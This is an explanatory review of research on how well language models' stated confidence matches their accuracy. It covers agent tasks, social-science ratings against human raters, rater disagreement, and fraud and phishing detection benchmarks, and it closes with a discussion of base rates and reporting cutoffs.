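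Models don't reliably become less overconfident as they work through a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77 percent confident on average, but only 31 percent of the tasks succeeded. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Opus 4.5, whose average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, with declines for both successful and failed tasks. One difference between the studies is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy to judge it. The contrast in results would fit the earlier finding that models state more confidence in answers labeled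 as their own.

The evidence is thinner for office work and general computer use. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the best models they tested finished fewer than 4 percent of 106 long workflows in business software, but they measured only completion. *CURA* (2026) compares agents' claims to have finished with the actual results on 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent, built on Qwen3.7-Plus, solved 80.3 percent of the tasks and never reported failure, while a much weaker agent reported failure 142 times. The stronger agent's claims of completion were right 80.7 percent of the time, so they gave the user almost no information beyond its overall success rate.

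Some of the newest models give estimates that are too high, and others give estimates that are too low. *AgentTime* (2026) had models predict their own scores on hidden software tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the model in the mathematics study, consistently predicted too high a score, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50 percent. Claude Opus 5 usually predicted a score more than 10 points too low. These are predicted scores rather than probabilities, but *rTaste* (2026) found a similar split when research agents forecast the results of experiments they had designed. Three GPT-6 models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 stated probabilities that were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. A correction that improves the estimates of one company's models could therefore make those of another's less accurate.

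Barkan and colleagues also tested how models act on their estimates. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, and accepting them all would therefore earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts they couldn't complete.

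After failing at some contracts, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more, mainly because they turned down more contracts. They became only slightly better at predicting which ones they could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after its own failures and roughly broke even throughout.

Training may help models choose tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a model of about 7 billion parameters in text-based simulated environments, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome of its tasks. The model got better at recognizing early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. It did not clearly learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

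## Judgments measured against human raters

The only standard for whether a text is polite, hateful or funny is what people say about it, whereas a test can settle whether an agent's software works. Social scientists increasingly use language models to make these judgments, which the models can do cheaply for thousands of texts, and some researchers keep only the ratings with high stated confidence.

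In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) tested whether language models' stated confidence is reliable. They gave eight models texts that people had already rated on 14 measures, including politeness, hate speech, funniness and how typical a text is of the Democratic Party.

### When a rating counts as correct

The models rated each text from 0 to 100, and few ratings will match a human score of, say, 63 exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore count a rating as correct if it is within a set distance of the human score. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's rating, $y$ for the human score and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $q$,

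$$P(|\hat{y}-y|\le\epsilon \mid \text{confidence}=q)=q$$

The paper gives 10 points as an example of the tolerance $\epsilon$, which would make any rating from 53 to 73 correct for a human score of 63. The prompt included this rule, asking for the probability that the rating was within $\epsilon$ points of the true value. A wider tolerance makes more ratings correct, so the measured error depends on the choice of $\epsilon$ unless models adjust their confidence to match. On LifeEval, models adjusted their confidence too little when the margin changed.

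The table gives averages over the 14 measures. The rank correlation is 1 if the model and the human raters put the texts in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.342 | 0.501 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.396 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.425 | 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.459 | 0.418 |
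| GPT-5-mini | 0.466 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.478 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.516 | 0.587 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.540 | 0.485 |

GPT-5-mini ranked the texts most like people did, but four models were better calibrated, with a lower expected calibration error (ECE). One reason is that a model can rank texts in the same order as people but still give them different ratings. If it rates every text 20 points lower than people do, its rank correlation is perfect, but none of its ratings is within 10 points of theirs.

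GPT-5-mini ranked texts about equally well for hate speech (0.627) and offensiveness (0.670), but its ECE was 0.780 for hate speech and only 0.077 for offensiveness. Its ECE and Brier score (0.700) for hate speech fit a model that states nearly 90 percent confidence and is right about 10 percent of the time. The scale used for the human scores may explain this. Wang and colleagues stretched a statistical scale to run from 0 to 100, and on such a scale an ordinary harmless post can score well above 0. A model that takes 0 to mean "no hate speech" would then be wrong about harmless posts, however well it understood them.

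A misread scale is unlikely to explain all of the miscalibration, since GPT-5-mini's ECE was above 0.3 on 12 of the 14 measures. Counting how often a model's repeated ratings agreed didn't help either, as a model can easily repeat a rating that people don't share. In a test on smaller samples, this method gave a higher ECE than stated confidence in seven of the eight models.

Token probabilities had much lower ECEs, from 0.180 to 0.228 in the four models that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. This may be partly luck. The token probability of "67" is the probability of that exact number, not of the range from 57 to 77, so it tends to be low, and the models' accuracy was also low.

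Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the stated confidence afterwards. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the observed share of correct ratings, lowered GPT-5-mini's average ECE on nine measures from 0.533 to 0.031. But it did so mostly by moving every confidence score close to the model's overall accuracy on the measure, which hides the doubtful ratings. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the order of the scores. But after temperature scaling, GPT-5-mini had a Brier score of 0.249, almost exactly what it would get by stating 50 percent every time. The most likely explanation for both results is that the original scores contained little information about which ratings were right, and rescaling cannot add that information.

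### A confidence filter applied to central bank minutes

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes minutes of its meetings. Economists call a sentence hawkish if it favors tighter monetary policy, such as higher interest rates, and dovish if it favors looser policy. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from 2018 to 2020, with 0 for extremely dovish and 100 for extremely hawkish. They counted ratings above 50 as hawkish and ratings below 50 as dovish, then calculated a stance for each date:

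$$\text{stance}=\frac{\text{hawkish sentences}-\text{dovish sentences}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Finally, they fitted a straight line to see how the stance varied with the change in consumer prices. The steeper the slope, the more hawkish the committee's language became as prices rose faster.

| Labels | Slope | Variation in stance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all sentences | 0.0855 | 70% |
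| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, only sentences with confidence above 90 | 0.0261 | 40% |

The filter was supposed to remove bad labels, but it moved the estimate further from the human value. An economist using the filtered ratings would have found less than a third of the effect found with the human labels.

Labeling errors can explain why the slope was too low even without a filter. Suppose the model labels a share $e$ of hawkish sentences dovish and the same share of dovish sentences hawkish. The measured stance is then $(1-2e)$ times the true one, and the slope shrinks by the same factor. If all the errors were of this kind, an error rate of 22 percent would reduce the slope from 0.0855 to 0.0477.

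If the filter had removed mostly errors, the slope should have risen again. It may have fallen because the model was especially confident in some of its wrong labels, or because the filter changed the mix of sentences. Suppose a set of minutes has 30 hawkish sentences, 10 dovish and 60 neutral, which gives a stance of 0.20. If the model is surest about the neutral sentences, the filter might keep 50 of them along with 8 hawkish and 2 dovish. The stance would then be 6/60, or 0.10, even if every remaining label were correct.

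Wang and colleagues attribute this second problem to miscalibration, but a perfectly calibrated model could also cause it, since calibration doesn't require a model to be equally sure about every kind of sentence. They calculated the human slope from all the sentences. Recalculating it from only the sentences that passed the filter would show whether the labels or the selection caused the harm. The example also covers only one model, one cutoff and 37 files of minutes, so it shows that a filter can do harm but not how often it does.

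Rating more texts wouldn't have solved the problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used 48 combinations of model, prompt and task to estimate how common politeness and offensiveness are, then checked how often the margin of error around each estimate included the value from human labels. For the median combination, it did so 45 percent of the time for politeness and 9 percent for offensiveness. The large number of ratings made the margins narrow, but they were centered on the wrong value. It is better to have people label a random sample of the texts, measure the model's bias on that sample and correct for it.

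### Calibration when raters disagree

Wang and colleagues compare each rating with a single human score, which hides how much the raters disagreed. Suppose the accountant asks whether a supplier's brochure is misleading, and 60 of 100 experts would say yes. The model does best by stating 100 percent if it is scored against the majority label, "yes", but 60 percent if it is scored against the distribution of votes.

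*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration in a way that fits the second approach. It keeps the usual formula but replaces the correct answer with the label chosen by a random rater. Answers stated with 60 percent confidence should then match a random rater's label 60 percent of the time. The table gives the squared error, which the Brier score averages, for three possible replies about the brochure.

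| Stated probability of "yes" | Error against the majority label | Average error against a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

Even the best reply has an average error of 0.24 against a randomly chosen expert, because nobody can predict which expert will be chosen. Baan and colleagues' perfect predictor, which states the exact split among raters, counts as calibrated under this definition.

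Either target can be reasonable, as long as everyone knows which one the number refers to. A company that must follow a panel's verdict needs the probability of a "yes" majority, which depends on the panel's size. If 60 percent of all experts would say yes, a panel of 100 will have a "yes" majority about 97 percent of the time, but a panel of five will have one only about 68 percent of the time. A company worried about how readers will react needs the share of people who would find the brochure misleading.

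Tao and colleagues show that calibrating a model against majority labels can make it worse at predicting raters' votes. In a small artificial example, raters split 70 to 30 on one group of cases and agreed on the rest. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels lowered ECE against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised ECE against randomly drawn votes from 0.063 to 0.096. The correction made the model more certain about the cases where raters disagreed.

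They found the same problem in real votes. ChaosNLI contains 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 votes on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows two models' ECE against votes drawn at random, after different corrections that adjust only the temperature.

| Labels used for the correction | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.278 | 0.360 |
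| Majority labels | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| Full distribution of votes | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| One random vote per pair | 0.028 | 0.032 |

When Tao and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction to majority labels, it did no better than temperature, so the main problem seems to have been the choice of labels. The last row shows that someone with a limited budget can correct a model's overall level of confidence with only one opinion on each case, as long as the expert who gives it is chosen at random.

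The only language models in these experiments, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, sort text into categories rather than write answers, and their confidence is the probability they assign to a category. The other tests used image classifiers, and the researchers simulated the votes in the two tests on skin diseases. The argument about what a model should state follows from the scoring rule, so it applies to any model, but the errors may be much larger or smaller for a chatbot's stated confidence.

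Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with human votes in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They asked Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B whether texts were sarcastic, positive or offensive, and converted each answer and its confidence into a probability for each label. Without further training, the models' probabilities differed from the share of raters who chose each label by an average of 0.22 to 0.42. Some of the gap came from wrong answers, especially on sarcasm, where both models were right only about half the time.

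Training on majority labels made the answers much more accurate but pushed many of the probabilities toward 0 or 1, even where people disagreed. When Lu and colleagues instead trained the models to reflect the raters' level of agreement, the average gap between the models' probabilities and the raters' shares fell to between 0.13 and 0.17. Much of the remaining gap may be noise, since most texts had only three to six raters. If 60 percent of all people would call a text offensive, a model that gave a probability of 0.6 would still differ from the share among five random raters by 0.17 on average. The training carried over only partly to other tasks. Qwen3's average gap on sarcasm was 0.26 after training on offensiveness, compared with 0.15 after training on sarcasm.

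### Agreement with itself and agreement with people

If a model hasn't been told which target to use, its stated confidence may describe something else. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They varied the task design, for example by presenting tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and compared the same stated confidence with four kinds of agreement.

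| Agreement with | ECE, offensive language | ECE, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model with another task design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| The majority of human raters | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| One human rater | 0.218 | 0.163 |

The models' stated confidence predicted fairly well whether a model would give the same label again, but less well whether people would agree with it. It also helped identify labels that would change under another design. For GPT-5.4, lower confidence identified the tweets with these unstable labels with an AUROC of 0.93. The last two rows differ because raters disagree. A single rater sometimes votes against the majority, so an overconfident model looks worse when its labels are compared with individual votes.

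Asking for confidence also changed the answers. The share of tweets the models called offensive rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points when they had to state a confidence. Putting the same tweets in batches lowered that share by 5.9 points and average confidence by 6.6 points. Across all combinations of model and design, the share labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53 percent. Reiter and colleagues conclude that dropping low-confidence labels can't replace trying several reasonable designs and comparing the results.

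Human labels also depend on the design of the labeling task, so they are not a fixed standard. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together made people label about 6 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, while the models labeled nearly 3 points more. Among designs that didn't ask for confidence, the models' results varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. However, the people and the models worked with different sets of designs.

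### Missing evidence and lasting disagreement

Suppose the model gives a 60 percent probability that the brochure is misleading. The number might reflect missing evidence, such as the product's test results, in which case more evidence would move it toward 0 or 100. Or the model might have all the relevant evidence, and the number might reflect expected disagreement among experts. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

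Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, illustrate the difference with two medical questions. Only one answer is correct when someone asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, so any doubt about insulin reflects missing knowledge. Several drugs are reasonable for type 2 diabetes, and a model that knew everything would still spread its probability over them. With $p^*_k$ for the true share of answer $k$ and $p_k$ for the model's probability, they divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

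$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k\log p_k}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k\log p^*_k}_{\text{true variation}}+\underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k\log\frac{p^*_k}{p_k}}_{\text{model's error}}$$

The table applies this to the stated 60 percent, using natural logarithms.

| What fully informed experts would say | True variation | Model's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 say yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
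| All say yes | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All say no | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model states the same number in all three cases, although its error ranges from zero to 0.92. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based on a model's predicted probabilities alone can determine its error. For any set of predicted probabilities over $K$ answers, one possible truth makes the error zero and another makes it at least $\log K$, which is 0.69 for a yes-or-no question. Their proof concerns predicted probabilities in general, but the same limit applies to a stated 60 percent on a yes-or-no question, because it implies 40 percent for the other answer.

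Experiments on stated confidence suggest that models mix up different kinds of uncertainty. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 factual questions in three versions. One had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers (such as either main faction in the English Civil War), and one left out a detail that the model needed. They scored how well confidence separated good answers from bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Averaged over five models, stated confidence scored 0.611 on questions with a single answer and 0.262 when several were acceptable, the largest fall among the 16 methods they tested. On the questions with several acceptable answers, GPT-4.1 still did fairly well, but Llama 3.3 70B did very badly.

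A question with several acceptable answers differs from one on which raters disagree. Any correct faction warrants full confidence, but a verdict shared by 60 percent of experts warrants only 60 percent confidence. If a model lowers its confidence whenever it can generate another answer, its confidence will be too low for the factions but may be about right for the brochure.

By contrast, when a question was missing a detail, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Goloburda and colleagues note that the user can remove this kind of uncertainty by clarifying the question. Many disputes about whether something is "misleading" may also shrink once someone specifies who the readers are and what they already know.

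The accountant therefore can't tell from a single number whether to look for more documents or accept that experts will differ. A better approach would be to ask the model how many of 100 experts with the same documents would call the brochure misleading, and then which missing document would change that number most. If the document exists, the accountant can add it and ask again in a new conversation. A large change would suggest that evidence had been missing, but a small one wouldn't rule that out, because the model might have given the document too little weight. Some questions, such as whether fraud occurred, have a factual answer even when experts differ, so a 60–40 split on one of them is itself a sign that evidence is missing.

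## Judging whether fraud is occurring

Most published tests of language models on fraud score only yes-or-no verdicts, so they can't show whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated. The clearest tests of stated confidence concern phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trustworthy to steal money or passwords. Most of the evidence on company accounts concerns how readily models flag possible fraud.

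### Stated probabilities of phishing and accounting fraud

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 1,500 emails, 49 percent of them phishing. Each model judged whether an email was phishing and stated its confidence in that verdict, from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. For an accuracy of $a$, that score is $a(1-a)$.

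| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.181 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.198 |

All three models would have scored better by stating the same confidence for every verdict. Their confidence may still have contained some information about which verdicts were doubtful, but miscalibration hurt their scores more than that information helped. The study's main subject was Jev, a decision model that returns a label and a confidence without writing any text. Its ECE was 0.159, hardly better than Nemotron's.

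The models also labeled too many emails as phishing. Gemini's published scores imply that it called 981 emails phishing, 682 of them correctly, and 519 legitimate, 461 of them correctly. It was right 70 percent of the time when it called an email phishing and 89 percent of the time when it called one legitimate, so the same stated confidence probably deserved less trust when the verdict was phishing.

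These emails are a poor substitute for settled fraud cases. The models saw the sender, the subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling mistakes, but not the message itself. The emails came from a public dataset whose contributor did not record how the labels were assigned.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, used the text of the emails and reported much lower ECEs, 0.030 for GPT-4 and 0.034 for Llama 3 8B. But they first rescaled the confidence scores with a temperature fitted to labeled emails, which a user who sees only the raw score can't do. The task was also easy. GPT-4 was right 96.6 percent of the time, so it would have had an ECE of 0.034 just by claiming certainty about every email.

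Accounting fraud is harder to judge. In *EDINET-Bench*, Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for the probability that a Japanese company's annual report was fraudulent. They scored the models' rankings and yes-or-no verdicts, but not their calibration. AUROC here is the chance that a fraudulent report got a higher probability than an honest one. When the models had both the figures and the text, it ranged from 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.73 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A random forest, an older statistical method that the researchers trained on labeled reports, reached 0.75 from the summary figures alone.

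GPT-5's probabilities were somewhat useful for telling fraudulent reports from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.67, but its verdicts were barely better than chance. Their correlation with the truth was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 saw only the summary figures, the correlation was 0.00 in every run, as it would be if the model gave every report the same verdict. If its verdicts followed its probabilities, nearly all the probabilities must have been on the same side of 50 percent, even though 54 percent of the reports were fraudulent.

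The models may have been less likely to suspect fraud because they were told in the prompt that an accountant had verified the report and that the numbers were consistent. Some models also treated the reputation of the company's auditor as evidence against fraud. That is reasonable in general, but every fraudulent report in the test had also been audited.

### False alarms on clean accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested a simpler skill, noticing when a company's financial statements don't add up. It used real figures from 43 large US companies. Models saw 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 in which Panda had changed one number, and had to judge, true or false, whether each set contained an error. The table covers all fourteen complete runs.

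| Model | Altered sets flagged | Clean sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged 95 to 100 percent of the clean accounts. Seven of those flagged every account, clean or altered, so their perfect record on the altered accounts doesn't show that they could tell the two apart.

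Much of the trouble came from a checklist in the prompt. One item was to check whether cash, receivables and inventory added up to total current assets. The simplified accounts left out other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, so the sum often fell short even when the accounts were clean. For Cisco, the three items came to $18.2 billion and the reported total was $35.0 billion. Panda read the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 cited a real gap of this kind. The model had done the arithmetic correctly but treated a missing figure as an error.

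A different prompt might therefore produce far fewer false alarms. Panda wrote a prompt that warns about missing items, but did not run it across the models. The checklist can't fully explain the false alarms, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set without the checklist.

Panda calls this a calibration problem, using "calibration" to mean how readily a model flags an error. The models gave no probabilities, so the results can't show whether judgments made with 90 percent confidence would have been right 90 percent of the time. A model could flag the right number of cases and still state confidence levels that are far too high.

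Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score partly because many of the altered numbers had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79 percent, still with no false alarms. With only 43 clean sets, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 percent. Two later models from the same company, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean set, so a firm that has tested one version can't assume the next will behave the same way. These runs date from March to May 2026 and don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

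### Missed deception in enforcement cases

Two of the models that flagged nearly everything in Panda's test flagged almost nothing in another. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In one task, models judged whether passages from company filings were misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, but GPT-5.5 flagged only 4 percent of them and GPT-4.1 only 6 percent. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and its reasoning mode on did best, flagging 24.5 percent.

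The two tests gave the models very different evidence. Panda's checklist drew attention to gaps in the figures, whereas Liu and colleagues showed only the company's own words. A sentence that attributes higher revenue to strong demand reads the same whether or not the sales were real. On that evidence alone, a low probability of deception may have been the sensible answer, and the models might have answered differently if they had seen the company's books. Some of the misses may also be due to placeholder text, which the researchers used when they could not find a corrected filing. Some of that text may have stayed in the test.

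In a second task, the models saw both the original and the corrected figures and judged whether management had explained the company's performance correctly. They answered "misleading" in 97 to 100 percent of 34 cases. That was always the right answer, so a model could have scored 100 percent by giving it every time without reading anything. Neither task included honest companies, so there is no way to calculate a false-alarm rate. If the researchers had asked for probabilities, a model that always stated a 100 percent chance of deception would have looked perfectly calibrated.

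In the third task, which is more informative, the models read investigators' description of the misconduct from the enforcement record and sorted it into one of five types, such as booking revenue too early or delaying expenses. Even GPT-5.5, which did best, got only 52 percent correct. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 37 percent.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks run software that flags transactions for possible money laundering, and most alerts are false alarms. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested whether a language model could pick out the alerts worth escalating for investigation, using mainly synthetic alerts modeled on a real bank's data. The last column below averages the share of escalations that were correct over all possible cutoffs, so higher is better.

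| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Escalations that were right | Average over cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78% | 18% | 0.41 |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% | 0.52 |
| Classifier using summary figures | 66% | 42% | 0.63 |
| Classifier using the transaction network | 71% | 46% | 0.69 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% | 0.71 |
| The same with extra consistency checks | 75% | 53% | 0.75 |

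On its own, the language model did worse than both ordinary classifiers. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the classifiers were trained on thousands of labeled alerts, while the language model had only a summary of the alert and some transactions. When it also had customer records, bank policies and similar past cases, it did slightly better than the classifiers, so its earlier performance was apparently limited more by missing information than by lack of ability.

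The language model's reasons were also unreliable when it worked alone. Only 62 percent of its citations referred to evidence it had received, compared with 96 percent when it had retrieved evidence to cite. Torres and colleagues had the system state its confidence in each recommendation, but they did not test whether those confidence levels were calibrated.

### Why a good test result may not transfer

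The share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate of fraud. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest cases. With $\pi$ for the base rate, the probability that a flagged case is fraud is

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 cases.

| Base rate | Frauds flagged | Honest cases flagged | Flags that are right |
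|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If a model stated 94 percent confidence in each flag, it would be perfectly calibrated in a test where half the cases were fraud, but overconfident by 80 points at a company where one case in a hundred is fraud.

*AuditCopilot* (2025) contains an example close to the third row. GPT-5-mini looked for 50 anomalies among 5,000 synthetic bookkeeping entries. It found all 50 but also flagged 466 normal entries, so about one flag in ten was right. If half the entries had been anomalies, the same error rates would have made 91 percent of the flags right. The paper gives the model's precision, normally the share of flags that are right, as 0.55, which matches the average of the share of flagged entries that were anomalies (10 percent)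 and the share of cleared entries that were normal (100 percent). Isolation Forest, a standard statistical method, also found all 50 anomalies, with 169 false alarms.

Researchers have good reason to include many frauds in their tests, because otherwise they would need a huge number of cases to measure how many the model catches. But the share of fraud in a test can be far higher than in reality. In Sugiura and colleagues' test, 54 percent of the reports were fraudulent. Over the ten years they covered, they found 668 corrections linked to fraud, compared with 41,691 annual reports, a ratio of about 1.6 percent.

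If only the mix of cases differs, we can correct a probability that was calibrated in the test. The correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{odds in use}=\text{odds in the test}\times\frac{\text{base-rate odds in use}}{\text{base-rate odds in the test}}$$

If a model is calibrated on a test where half the cases are fraud, its 99 percent confidence that a case is fraud means odds of 99 to 1. When only one case in a hundred is fraud, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are even and the probability of fraud falls to 50 percent. To justify 95 percent confidence at that lower rate, the model would need to state 99.95 percent in the test. Models that mostly answer 90, 95 or 100 percent rarely give such a precise number.

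This correction assumes that frauds look the same in both places, and that honest cases do too. That often won't be true. If the accountant uses the model only for invoices that already look odd, the honest ones will be harder to clear than those in a random sample. Fraudsters also adapt. Panda changed only one number, but as the paper points out, someone falsifying accounts would adjust the other figures to match.

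A language model also lacks the base rate for a test or a company unless someone supplies it. Its 94 percent may rest on a rough guess about how common fraud is, or on no base rate at all. The accountant should include the company's best estimate of its fraud rate in the request, then try a rate ten times higher with the same invoices. If the model's answer barely changes, it isn't using the base rate properly.

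### What enforcement records leave out

Estimating the base rate is difficult because the records contain only known fraud. Sugiura and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read companies' stated reasons for correcting 6,712 annual reports, and the model classified 668 of the corrections as related to fraud. The researchers reviewed all 668, and fewer than 5 percent seemed to be about something else. They took the reports they treated as honest from randomly chosen companies, after excluding known frauds, but nobody investigated whether those companies were honest.

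Hidden fraud can leave a model badly calibrated in use even when it barely changes the test results. If only one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for US companies, the 668 known frauds would imply about 1,300 hidden ones among the other 41,000 reports, or roughly 3 percent of them. Only about three of the 102 "honest" reports in the test would then be mislabeled, which would hardly change any model's AUROC. But the base rate of fraud would triple, from 1.6 to 4.8 percent, and so would the average probability that a calibrated model should state.

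Nobody knows precisely what share of frauds go unrecorded, and the share varies by setting. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) takes the same approach as the study of Greek tax audits, again assuming that every fraud was equally likely to be recorded. For 550 firms, it estimates that 14 percent of frauds, or about five cases, went unrecorded, with a range from 3 to 28 percent.

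Later enforcement also doesn't show what a reader could have known at the time. Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *VERA-8B* that a later SEC case shows which company and period deserved investigation, but not what evidence the original filing contained. The absence of a case doesn't clear the filing either. When they trained their audit model, they therefore counted a filing as risky only if it contained a specific passage that supported the finding. If a company was later punished but its filing contained no such passage, they trained the model to abstain.

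This gives the model a question it can answer from the document, but the question is no longer about fraud. Liu and Chen's nine risk categories include weak internal controls, a change of auditor and doubts about the company's survival. An honest company's filing can raise several of these concerns.

Enforcement cases are probably unusual in other ways too. Regulators have limited staff and need evidence that will hold up, so they may prefer frauds that are large or easy to prove. A model that is calibrated on such cases might be badly wrong about small or well-hidden frauds.

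### Fact, intent and law

Even with perfect records, "fraud" combines several questions. Suppose the March invoices seem to charge again for goods that the supplier delivered in February. The accountant needs to know whether the invoices are false, whether the amounts are large enough to matter, and whether the supplier did it on purpose. The probability of fraud is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the answers before it were yes:

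$$P(\text{fraud})=P(\text{false})\times P(\text{material}\mid\text{false})\times P(\text{intent}\mid\text{false and material})$$

If a model gives a 95 percent probability that the invoices are false, 90 percent that the amounts matter and 60 percent that the falsification was deliberate, the probability of fraud is only 51 percent. A model that gives a 95 percent probability of fraud could be right about the invoices and still be far too confident that fraud occurred.

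Each part requires different evidence. Delivery records can settle whether the goods arrived once or twice. Whether the amounts matter is partly a judgment. Accountants often start from a threshold of 5 percent, but the SEC warns against relying on any number alone, so competent people may disagree. Judging intent requires evidence that usually isn't in the invoices, such as emails or a record of who approved the payments. More invoices could make the model nearly certain of double billing without showing whether it was a scheme or a software error.

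The legal definition of fraud and the standard of proof also depend on the country and on whether the case is civil or criminal.

The studies in this section test different parts of the question. Panda's models looked for inconsistent numbers, which can occur without dishonesty. Liu and colleagues' models judged whether a company's words were misleading. A phishing label comes closer to a judgment of intent, since people rarely send fake bank notices by accident. Good calibration on one of these tasks doesn't imply good calibration on the others.

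The accountant will learn more by asking for each probability separately. At least the first can often be checked within days, so the accountant can build a record of how well the model does. With a single probability for "fraud", the accountant may never find out whether the model was right.

### What a 95 percent cutoff assumes

Suppose the company adopts the rule "report only above 95 percent". This assumes something about costs before it assumes anything about the model. If a correct report gains $B$ and a false accusation costs $C$, reporting is worthwhile when

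$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

A cutoff of 95 percent is right when a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a correct report does good. That cutoff might suit a call to the police. If the report only asks a colleague to look at the invoices, a false alarm does much less harm and the cutoff should be lower.

The rule also assumes that the number is the probability of fraud, rather than of something odd in the accounts, and that it reflects the company's own base rate of fraud. The number has to be accurate among the cases that pass the cutoff, not just on average, because overestimates are more likely to pass. Models often give multiples of five, so a cutoff of "above 95" could exclude many cases that "95 or above" would include.

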